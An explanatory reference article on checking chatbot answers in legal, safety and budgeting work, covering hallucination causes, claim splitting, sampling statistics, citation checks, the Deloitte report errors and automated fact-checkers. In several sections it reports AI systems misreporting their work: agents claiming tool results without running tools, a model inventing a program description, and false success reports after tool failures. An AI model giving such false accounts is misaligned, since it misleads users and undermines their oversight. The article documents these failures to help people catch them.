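# Verifying chatbot output on legal, safety and budgetary tasks: methods and their costs

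## What verifying a chatbot's answer involves

Verifying a chatbot's answer means checking it against something other than the answer itself before relying on it. Lawyers use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find court decisions, safety officers use them to draft risk assessments, and finance staff use them to build budgets. These people remain answerable for the result, including any invented or unsupported content that the chatbot presents as fact, which researchers call hallucination. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on language models in law, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Checking guards against such errors, but it takes time and often an expert, and it can use up the hours the chatbot saved.

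The following answer, made up for illustration, has three different faults:

> The US Supreme Court decided *Miranda v. Arizona* in 1972. The decision requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Anything a person says to police without that warning is therefore inadmissible in court. I checked these points against the text of the opinion.

Assume that the chatbot had no search tool and opened no document while producing this.

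The year is wrong, since the Court decided the case in 1966. This is a failure of factual accuracy, which means that a claim (one statement that can be true or false and that a reader can check separately) is false. The word "therefore" marks a failure of logical coherence. The ruling covers people whom police question in custody, and someone who walks into a police station and volunteers a confession is neither in custody nor under questioning. The conclusion would not follow from the sentence before it even if the year were correct. The final sentence fails on truthfulness, which concerns how an answer describes what the chatbot read, what it did and how certain the result is.

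Each fault needs a different check. A reader can look up the correct year on a court's website and find the faulty inference by comparing the conclusion with its premises. The statement about checking can only be tested against a record of what the software did. That false statement may do the most damage, because a reader who believes it will skip the search that would have caught the wrong year.

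False reports of this kind occur in practice. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined logged runs of 13 agents (language models connected to tools, in this case simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail systems). In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agents reported tool results without having run any tool. These rates are weak evidence about current products, because the models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old, and much of the effect came from test software that accepted a final answer before the requested tool had run. A more informative result came from people who graded a sample of the answers against descriptions of the tasks, without the correct values. In eight cases, at least two of the three graders accepted a plausible result even though the agent had run no tool to obtain it.

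*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in September 2026. The model produced accurate tables from result files and, in the same tone, a made-up description of what one of the project's programs did. It retracted the description after the user noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. One session gives no error rate, but it does show that accurate figures in one part of an answer don't guarantee that the sentences around them are accurate. Missing documents can produce the same fault. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites a test by OpenAI in which OpenAI's o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time.

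None of this requires an intention to deceive. Lying presupposes knowledge of the truth, and the way a chatbot produces text does not.

### Why fluent wording is no evidence of truth

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then the software adds one of the likelier tokens and repeats the process. The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Grammar, legal phrasing and a confident tone recur throughout that text, so the model reproduces them equally well in true and false sentences. For example, it can give the wrong year for a court decision as fluently as the right one. Many chatbots now also use retrieval, which fetches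 documents for the model to draw on. This gives the model better material, but it still generates sentences in the same way.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why some of those sentences will be false even if the training text contains no errors. They turn the language model into a sorter of statements. It receives a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The share of wrong labels then sets a floor under the share of errors the model produces when it writes freely:

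error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ, which is usually small after pretraining, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. For example, if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, no pattern links the name to the date, so the sorting is close to guesswork and the mislabelling rate approaches one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every correct one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The floor is then close to 100%.

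A related result suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear often. By the same reasoning, a current chatbot is unlikely to misdate a famous case like *Miranda*, but the docket number of an obscure ruling or the price of a rarely sold part deserves more suspicion.

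Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this training. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. If each wrong answer loses L points, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), or 75% for a penalty of three. When Kalai and colleagues stated that penalty in the question, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below the zero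 they would have received for declining every question. This scoring roughly matches the needs of a user for whom one wrong figure outweighs three right ones.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Training then rewards the confident style whether or not the content is right. Style also affects readers' trust. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong.

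Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that it is inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, while the OpenAI paper treats "I don't know" as a valid response. Either way, users still have to check any definite answer they get from an existing model.

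How often a checker finds an error depends on the model, and published figures age quickly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 published comparisons of language models and finds that the tested models were a median of 474 days old when the results appeared online. An error rate is therefore of little use without a model name and a date. Findings conflict on how often models invent references. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) describes a Stanford re-test of 50 known weaknesses on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the weaknesses had practically vanished and the newest models hardly ever invented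 references, though their tendency to agree with the user had grown. The Stanford test included newer models, which may explain part of the difference. If the Stanford finding carries over to professional work, reviewers will meet fewer nonexistent sources and spend more of their effort judging what real sources support.

### Four modes of chatbot work

How much checking an answer needs depends on the task. In *Beware of botshit*, Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) propose deciding this by asking how much the truth of the answer matters for the task and how easy the answer is to verify. "Botshit" is their term for hallucinated content that a person uses uncritically. The two questions come from risk management, where analysts ask how severe a failure would be and how likely someone is to detect it. Two possible answers to each question give four modes of work, and they assign a characteristic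 risk to each.

| Mode | Truth matters | Verification | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | Little | Hard | Asking what airport security could learn from casinos | Ignorance: users overlook useful or harmful output |
| Authenticated | A great deal | Hard | Planning a large investment in an industry with little reliable data | Miscalibration: users trust the output too much or too little |
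| Automated | A great deal | Easy | Pre-approving bank loans, with a trained banker checking | Routinization: the person checking stops paying attention |
| Autonomous | Little | Easy | Answering routine customer inquiries | Black boxing: users do not know how the tool works or where it fails |

The names can mislead because automated work still includes a check by a person, as the banker's role shows. The chatbot largely runs by itself only in autonomous work. An answer counts as easy to verify when a reviewer can compare it with settled, accessible facts, such as a dictionary's definition of a word. Verification is hard when someone must first assemble the evidence, and for some forecasts no evidence exists yet. A reviewer of next year's budget, for example, can check today's prices and the arithmetic but cannot look up next year's sales.

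*How to deal with the tsunami of AI-generated hallucinations* (2024), McCarthy's Globe & Mail version of the framework, classes much legal, journalistic, academic and health care work as authenticated work. The risk in such work is miscalibration. People who overrate a chatbot check too little and let errors through, while those who distrust it too much lose the benefit of using it because they check everything at length or reject sound answers. Hannigan and colleagues recommend recording how often the chatbot's output proves right, as good forecasters do with their own predictions. Without such a record, users have little to judge by except the chatbot's tone, which is a poor guide.

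Hannigan and colleagues offer examples of how the framework sorts work, but they do not measure how well people sort their own tasks. One example, which treats customer inquiries as low-stakes work, is shaky. The newspaper article also recounts how an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a bereavement fare and the airline had to pay damages. Most bad answers to airline inquiries are harmless, but labelling the whole category low-stakes obscures the few that are not.

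### One document, several modes

The same difficulty arises within a single document. A contractor might ask a chatbot for a plan to replace a factory roof, with the applicable regulations, a list of hazards and a budget. Asking for a better project title is augmented work. A standard reply to neighbours about working hours can be autonomous. Adding up the crane hire costs is automated work, because the total must be correct and a spreadsheet can check it in seconds.

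For the legal part, a search in an official database usually settles whether a cited regulation or court case exists. Checking whether the case supports the argument is much harder. This distinction is central to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026). A real case may come from the wrong jurisdiction, a later ruling may have displaced it, or the court may have decided a narrower question at a different stage of the proceedings. To find out, someone who knows what to look for has to read the decision. In the *Miranda* answer, a search would have confirmed the case and corrected the year, but it would not have caught the faulty conclusion.

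Checking whether the hazard list is complete is harder still, because the reviewer can look up each hazard on the list but not one that was left out. If the list covers falls, lifting and bad weather but omits fragile skylights, every line in it can be correct and a worker can still fall through the roof. To find the gap, the contractor needs a source that does not depend on the list, such as a site inspection, accident records or a colleague who has done similar jobs. Even then, the check can only make it more likely that the list is complete, because no database contains every hazard of a particular roof.

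Hannigan and colleagues acknowledge that their modes sometimes overlap. The roof plan example suggests applying the two questions to each claim separately. A contractor who treats the whole plan as authenticated work will use an expert's time to check sums and titles, while one who treats it all as automated because the first few citations checked out will miss the problem with the skylights.

### What verification costs

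Checking a chatbot's answer takes time, money and expertise. The reviewer must first find sources, which may take a minute for a published regulation and days for the accident history of a type of roof. The reviewer must then read them, and the reading time grows with the length of the sources as well as the number of claims, so checking a one-line statement about a court decision can require reading forty pages. Some of the work requires expert judgement, such as deciding whether a precedent fits the facts or a safety margin is adequate. More hours from a junior employee do not replace that judgement, so the expense depends as much on the reviewer's rate of pay as on the time taken.

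Reviewers also spend time on false alarms, which are correct statements that a check flags as errors. Suppose a checking tool flags 20 statements in the roof plan and 12 of them are wrong. The tool's precision, the share of flagged items that really are errors, is 60%. The reviewer still has to investigate the other eight, which takes 80 minutes at ten minutes each and doesn't improve the plan. A more sensitive tool may find more real errors but still not be worth using if it raises many more false alarms.

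The last part of the work is correcting any errors. Replacing a wrong hourly wage in a budget means finding the right one, recalculating every total that depends on it and checking that none still uses the old figure. An error therefore takes less work to fix if it is caught before colleagues have used it in their own work.

Hannigan and colleagues relay a concern that chatbots let people produce plausible nonsense with no effort, while establishing the truth takes as much work as before. Any estimate of what a chatbot saves should therefore include the cost of verification and the expected losses from errors that remain after checking. Delegation breaks even when these costs make it as expensive as doing the work oneself. Skipping the check can also shift the burden to other people. *Commit or Abstain?* points out that when a lawyer files citations without looking them up, someone else has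 to check them, and the court then has to hold hearings and decide on sanctions.

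## Splitting an answer into claims and choosing which to check

Before a reviewer can judge each claim by its stakes and its ease of verification, someone has to take the answer apart. The work goes in this order:

1. List every claim in the answer, leaving out opinions that nobody could prove true or false.
2. Rewrite each claim so that someone who has not seen the rest of the answer would understand it correctly.
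3. Note which claims depend on which others.
4. Rate the harm that would follow if each claim were false.
5. Decide which claims to check one by one and which to check by sample.

Suppose the plan for the factory roof contains this paragraph, made up for illustration:

> Replacing the roof is a sensible investment. It covers 1,200 square metres and contains no fragile material, so workers can cross it without crawling boards. The crew will replace 100 square metres a day and will need the crane for 12 working days.

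The first sentence is an opinion and drops out. The rest contains five claims. (Crawling boards spread a person's weight over a weak surface.)

| No. | Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Depends on | Harm if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The factory roof covers 1,200 square metres | None | Wrong quantities, duration and cost |
| 2 | The factory roof contains no fragile material | None | A worker falls through |
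| 3 | Workers can cross the factory roof without crawling boards | 2 | A worker falls through |
| 4 | The crew will replace 100 square metres of the factory roof a day | None | Late finish, extra wages |
| 5 | The roof replacement will need the crane for 12 working days | 1 and 4 | Extra crane hire |

Noting which claims depend on others saves work. If an inspection finds a fragile skylight, claim 2 is false and claim 3 loses its only support. If claim 2 holds, claim 3 still needs its own check, because a roof can be unsafe for other reasons. Claim 5 follows from claims 1 and 4 by division, but only if the crane stays on site every working day. The paragraph doesn't state that assumption, so the reviewer should add it to the list as a sixth claim.

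Professional fact-checkers also rank claims before checking them. According to *Attacks by Content* (2025), they start with the most harmful claims because finding evidence takes a lot of work. The paper suggests checks that take less work where little is at stake. *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset for training software to select claims, counts a claim as worth checking if it bears on health, safety or public policy, or if people dispute it. *WildClaims* (2025) gives "Cows drink water" as an example of an assertion that needs no check.

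These criteria suit public debate. For professional work, a better test is whether an error is material, meaning that it would change a decision or cause a loss if uncaught. For example, nobody disputes the area of a factory roof, but a wrong figure would make the whole budget wrong.

### How models split text and where the split fails

A language model can list the claims in an answer. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) of Microsoft Research describe Claimify, a method that works through an answer sentence by sentence. The model first removes anything that can't be verified. It then looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" with no clear referent, and drops the sentence if the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning. Finally, it splits the rest into standalone claims and puts inferred words in square brackets so that a reviewer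 can see what it added.

In a test of Claimify that used GPT-4o to split Microsoft Copilot answers into claims, the source text supported 99% of the claims, but they captured only 87.6% of the verifiable details. VeriScore, a more selective method, was equally faithful and captured 56.1%. A reviewer who works only from such a list won't check the missing details, so it helps to compare the list with the original answer first and read the sentences that the model dropped.

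Some claims lose context when an answer is split. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the list says only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes health care regulations and wrongly mark the claim false. When they checked claims with and without the missing context, the two verdicts differed for about 12% of Claimify's claims.

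Splitting an answer into claims can also separate a statement from its qualifiers. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One older method puts the population figure, the date and the exclusion in separate claims. A checker who compares the figure alone with a total that includes the overseas departments will reject a correct statement. TriQua keeps the qualifiers attached to the main statement but judges each separately, so it can show that the year is wrong. Legal and safety texts depend heavily on such qualifiers, for example "unless the tenant agrees" or "up to three metres".

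The opposite fault is a list full of trivial claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) found that FActScore, a widely used older method, produced claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases in which splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They found lost context, excessive splitting, vague references and altered meanings. The lost context included links between claims, such as the "so" that joins claims 2 and 3 in the roof plan. When they had a model look for these faults in its own list and revise it, balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on supported and unsupported texts) rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for FActScore's lists on one set of ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The revision takes only one extra prompt,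 but the gain was below one point on a set of short political claims.

### How finely to split

Splitting a claim into parts can expose a false part that a checker might otherwise miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how an automated checker may approve a three-part claim because the evidence strongly supports two of the parts. When the checker judges each part separately, one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim.

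However, each additional claim needs its own search and verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting multiplied the cost of checking by two to four, while GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Magomere and colleagues compared several ways of splitting with Llama 3 models and scored each by F1, which combines detection rate and precision. Their own method produced an average of 8.14 claims per text and scored 71.75%. FActScore produced nearly three times as many claims, 22.92, but scored only 65.51%. A method that averaged just 1.66 claims also did worse, scoring 65.91%, and it recognised only 8% of the long Copilot answers that contained unsupported content.

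Hu and colleagues explain the conflicting results as a trade-off. Splitting pays when

A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on a simple part or on the whole text, e is the chance that a single search misleads it, and E is the combined chance of error from splitting and from all the searches that follow. If a checker judges 80% of whole texts and 90% of parts correctly, and e is 5%, splitting helps only when E stays below about 16%. A strong checker has less to gain because it already handles whole texts well. In their tests on Wikipedia claims, FActScore's splitting raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy by two points and lowered a stronger checker's by nine. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. Qwen3.5-122B scored 87.6% on short claims when it judged them whole and 83.5% when it split them with TriQua.

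The evidence supplied with each part of a claim matters as much as the splitting. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B judge rumours from Twitter. Its F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.63 when each part came with its own evidence and a correct verdict on that part. Repeating the same evidence after every part brought no reliable gain, and on a larger collection of claims the score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. The gain also disappeared when the researchers withheld the correct verdicts, which nobody has in practice. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting hurt the checking of numerical claims, mainly because some sub-questions led the model to side issues.

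In these experiments, software mostly gave one verdict on a whole text. A human reviewer also needs to know where an error is, which is a reason to split somewhat more. A workable rule is to split a sentence only where its parts need different evidence. Checking the roof's area takes a measurement and checking its material takes an inspection, so they are two claims. The sentence about France can stay whole because one population table is enough to check it.

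### Why long answers are risky

Even a low error rate adds up over a long answer. If an answer contains 60 claims, each 98% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial requests, measured the same effect in answers from the Kimi K3 model, which it sorted into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, although the error rate per claim stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. A supplier's claim that its chatbot is "96% accurate" is therefore little help in predicting how many reports will be free of errors.

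Longer answers can also have a higher error rate per claim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. The better explanation for the drop was that the model used its most reliable knowledge first and then turned to details it knew less well. Early mistakes were not the main cause, since planting a false birth date in the first sentence did not make the rest less accurate. A shorter answer therefore contains fewer claims, and a larger share of them are probably correct.

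The 30% figure assumes that one error does not make another more likely, but real errors often cluster. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) rated 12,681 claims from 1,448 chatbot conversations and classed 95.7% as accurate. If errors were independent and every conversation had the average of nearly nine claims, about 68% of the conversations would have contained no inaccurate claim. The actual share was 75%, partly because the conversations varied in length. Clustering was much stronger in *AgenticFinBench*, where the worst tenth of the questions held between 38% and 93% of each system's unconfirmed claims. Clustering leaves more answers entirely correct, but a faulty answer then tends to contain several errors. A reviewer who finds one error should next check the claims that share its source or depend on it.

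### What a sample can show

Checking a random sample costs less than checking everything, but it misses errors more often than many people expect. Suppose 3 of 60 claims are false and a reviewer checks 20 at random. The reviewer misses all three if they all fall among the 40 unchecked claims, and the chance of that is

40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58 ≈ 29%

To bring the chance of missing all three errors below 5%, the reviewer would have to check 38 of the 60 claims. Even when a sample of 20 includes an error, it usually misses at least one other, since the chance of finding all three is about 3%. A reviewer can therefore use a sample to detect that an answer is unreliable, but not to correct it fully.

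Even if a sample of claims contains no errors, the rest of the answer may contain some. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three: if *n* checks find nothing, the upper limit for the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Thirty clean checks therefore still allow an error rate near 10%. The exact limit, the rate at which 30 checks in a row would find nothing only 5% of the time, is 9.5% by the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At that rate, a budget with 2,000 prices would have about 190 wrong ones. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean checks.

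The rule of three assumes a set much larger than the sample. If an answer has only 60 claims, checking 30 and finding no errors gives somewhat more assurance than the rule implies, though four of the unchecked claims could still plausibly be false.

All of these figures require choosing the claims at random, for example by numbering them and using a spreadsheet to pick. Reviewers who check whatever looks suspicious may find more errors, but they can't infer the overall error rate from them. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes this bias in published fact-checks, which favour claims that turned out to be false or misleading. Picking the claims about which the chatbot sounds unsure can underrepresent confident errors, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which recommends weighting the results by the size of each group. Suppose an answer has 50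 confident claims and 10 hedged ones, and the reviewer checks 10 of each. If one of the confident claims and four of the hedged ones are wrong, the unweighted error rate is 5/20, or 25%, while weighting by group size gives an estimate of (50 × 10% + 10 × 40%) / 60, or 15%.

When errors are clustered, the 29% figure still holds if the reviewer draws single claims at random from the whole list, but not if they check 20 claims in a row or all the claims in one chapter. For example, a reviewer might check ten prices from each of three suppliers in a budget that draws on many. If each supplier's price list is either wholly current or wholly out of date, the 30 checks amount to only three independent ones. Three clean results are consistent with an error rate of up to 63%. Checking prices from more suppliers would reveal far more than checking more prices from the same three.

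A reviewer cannot find an omission, such as the skylights missing from the hazard list, by checking a sample of the answer's claims, or even all 60, because the omitted item is not among them.

### Which claims need a full check

A reviewer should check every claim that could lead to injury, a breach of the law or a different decision if it were false. The reviewer should also check claims that many others depend on, even if they look harmless. In the roof paragraph, claims 2 and 3 need a full check because a life may depend on them, and claim 1 needs one because the duration and cost follow from it. Claims 4 and 5 affect only time and money, but sampling from just two claims would save almost no work, so the reviewer may as well check both.

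Checking a sample is enough when there are many similar claims, each error would do little harm, and the user can accept that some errors will remain. For example, a sample might be enough for the descriptions of 2,000 stock items, but the ten most expensive items in the same budget should all be checked. The user should decide beforehand what error rate is acceptable and choose the sample size accordingly. If the sample contains a material error, the reviewer should check the whole group that item came from, since other items may have similar errors.

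### Asking for output that is easier to check

The prompt can reduce the cost of all this work. A request for the roof plan might include these instructions:

> Number each factual claim. For each one, copy the exact words from the source that support it and give the document and page. List every assumption. Show each calculation as a formula with units. State what you could not confirm. Leave out background I did not ask for.

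An exact quotation is more useful than a page number for checking a claim against its source. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) reports that models miscount positions in a text. Its method therefore has the model supply a verbatim quotation, uses ordinary software to search the document for it, and drops the claim if no passage matches closely enough. A reviewer can search for the quotation in a PDF reader in a few seconds, but still has to judge whether the quotation, read in context, supports the claim.

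Listed assumptions and visible formulas show how a result was derived from the evidence. A contractor given "1,200 m² ÷ 100 m² per day = 12 days, assuming the crane stays on site throughout" can spot the doubtful assumption, which would be missing from an answer of "12 days" alone. For a budget, the user should ask for a spreadsheet with working formulas instead of typed totals, so that correcting a price also updates the total.

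Specific instructions prevent false reports of success better than a general instruction to be transparent. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested how six models reported on tasks after a tool had failed. Without either kind of instruction, 22.8% of the reports falsely described the task as successful. A general instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a fixed format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. A reviewer who relies on the evidence field should still compare it with the software's log.

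## Checking claims against sources, by hand and by machine

A quotation with a page number shows a reviewer where to look, but the chatbot may have invented both. To check a claim by hand, a reviewer should:

1. Find the source without using the chatbot's link, for example by searching for the title in a library catalogue, an official register or the publisher's website.
2. Confirm that the source exists and that its author, title and date match the citation.
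3. Read the relevant passage and enough of the surrounding text to catch exceptions.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim as worded.
5. Check whether a newer version has replaced the source and whether its publisher is in a position to know.

Step 4 takes the most judgement. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, includes rules for this step that people can use too. The rules allow four verdicts on a citation: supported, partly supported, contradicted, and insufficient material. The checker must keep every condition, date and quantity in the claim, and a source that covers only one part of a claim gives partial support. For example, a data sheet showing that new roof panels can bear a worker's weight does not establish whether thirty-year-old panels can.

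Even experts often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared statements from AI-written medical conclusions with published reviews of the evidence and labelled each statement "supported", "not supported" or "contradicted". They chose the same label only 69% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other. It is therefore worth having a second reader check any claim on which someone's safety depends.

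### A real citation can still be wrong

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, found that the citations did not confirm 10–20% of claims. One report said the UK competition authority had closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but linked to the authority's own case page, which gave the closing date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a web page that had never existed. The reviewer has to correct the claim in the first case and replace the source in the second, so it helps to record separately whether the citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

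Checking only that sources exist would miss most of the citation problems in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of biomedical research questions. A language model assessed 4,649 citations with genuine identifiers, produced by DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1. It judged that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. A second model put the unsupported share at 10.6%. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests Chinese legal research reports, also scores separately whether a source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it applies to the claim.

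Claims without a citation need checking too. According to *DEER* (2025), automated citation checkers typically skip them, even though their source is often cited a sentence or a section earlier.

### The Deloitte reports

In 2025, two governments published reports by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited works that did not exist. The Australian report, 237 pages long, examined the computer systems behind automated welfare penalties and cost about A$440,000. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed a citation to a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. According to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a journalist's enquiry reached the department on 22 August, weeks after publication.

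The report cited two nonexistent books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford and an apparently nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams. It gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title and cited it in support of a principle of software design, but the article argues against excessive conditions in social security. The report also misquoted a court case and attributed invented words to the judge.

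In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that staff had used AI tools just before delivery to format a complete source list with draft citations and to shorten a finished summary of the court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. References that were sound during the research can therefore become wrong during editing, so someone has to check the final version.

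The department demanded that Deloitte return the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid. Deloitte (2025) apologised and acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but stood by its findings.

In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan for its health care workforce. In November 2025, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified four false citations in the plan, partly by asking the supposed authors. One of them, Martha MacLeod, said her team never did the cost-effectiveness study attributed to it and never had the financial data for one. Another citation linked to a real article in the journal it named, but on a different subject.

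Deloitte Canada told Paoli (2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*) that it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations and that the corrections did not affect its findings. No refund had been announced by then. In May 2026 the province's accounting regulator told a complainant that it had no jurisdiction over Deloitte's consulting company, according to Ricochet and The Independent.

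The manual procedure would have caught all of these errors:

| Error | Report | Step that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent books and articles | Both | 2: confirm that the source exists |
| Real article with a false title | Australia | 2: compare the title |
| Working link to an unrelated article | Newfoundland and Labrador | 1: search for the title instead of following the link |
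| Invented quotation from a judge | Australia | 3: read the judgment |
| Article cited for a point it does not make | Australia | 4: compare the passage with the claim |

If a check takes ten minutes and the reviewer costs A$200 an hour, the Australian refund alone would have paid for about 2,900 checks.

### How a search-based checker works

Software can carry out a version of the same procedure. Given the false *Miranda* answer from the start of this reference, a typical checker would go through these steps:

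1. **Claim:** A language model splits the answer into claims, including "The US Supreme Court decided *Miranda v. Arizona* in 1972."
2. **Search query:** The model writes a query such as "Miranda v. Arizona year decided".
3. **Retrieved passages:** A search engine returns short extracts from web pages, several of which give the year as 1966.
4. **Verdict:** The model compares the claim with the extracts and labels it unsupported or contradicted.
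5. **Combined score:** The software calculates the share of claims that the evidence supports.

If the checker finds support for the claim about police warnings and rejects the ones about the year and about inadmissible statements, the answer scores one out of three, or 33%. The statement about having checked the opinion does not count, because a web search cannot test it.

A simple share rewards short answers, because an answer with one correct claim scores 100%. Some checkers therefore also compare the number of supported claims, S, with an expected number, K. If N is the total number of claims, precision here means S/N, recall means S/K, and the combined score is

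F1@K = 2 × (S/N) × (S/K) / (S/N + S/K)

If 24 of 30 claims are supported and 40 supported claims were expected, precision is 80%, recall is 60% and the combined score is about 69%. These scores don't account for the harm an error could cause. A roof plan with 29 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 97% even if the unsupported claim is about fragile skylights, so a reviewer needs to see the verdict on each claim.

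SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, made this approach well known. It uses up to 13 calls to check each claim: eight to a language model and five to a web search engine. Two of the model calls are used to make the wording self-contained and check the claim's relevance, five to write search queries and one to reach a verdict. SAFE repeats these calls for every claim, even when several concern the same person or event.

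### Newer checkers that search less

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this repetition by training small language models to check an answer as a whole. The model groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts immediately. Otherwise, it runs a search and summarises the results in a short note that it can use for related claims.

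The version of EAVer based on Qwen3-8B averaged 3.14 searches per answer, compared with 106.90 for SAFE and 15.62 for the earlier method that used the fewest. It was also more accurate than SAFE, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 73.4% and 74.1% on two test sets, compared with SAFE's 63.4% and 62.1%. But it still accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in the first set and 36% in the second.

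The model's confidence did not consistently predict its accuracy. Its verdicts were correct for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague searches. For example, if the model is asked whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, it may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and confuse the two years.

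*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves work by checking most sentences whole. It maps how a sentence links the people, things and dates it mentions. If everything is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, the model checks the sentence in one go. Otherwise, it checks each link, turns the unresolved parts into new claims and searches again.

With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck averaged 21 searches and 26 calls per answer, while SAFE averaged 94 and 125. ElementCheck's balanced accuracy across three datasets was 64.8%, against 53.5% for SAFE, barely better than guessing. However, ElementCheck reached verdicts on only 81% of the sentences, compared with 96% for SAFE. The best result, with Qwen3-235B, was 70.4% accuracy on 94% of the sentences.

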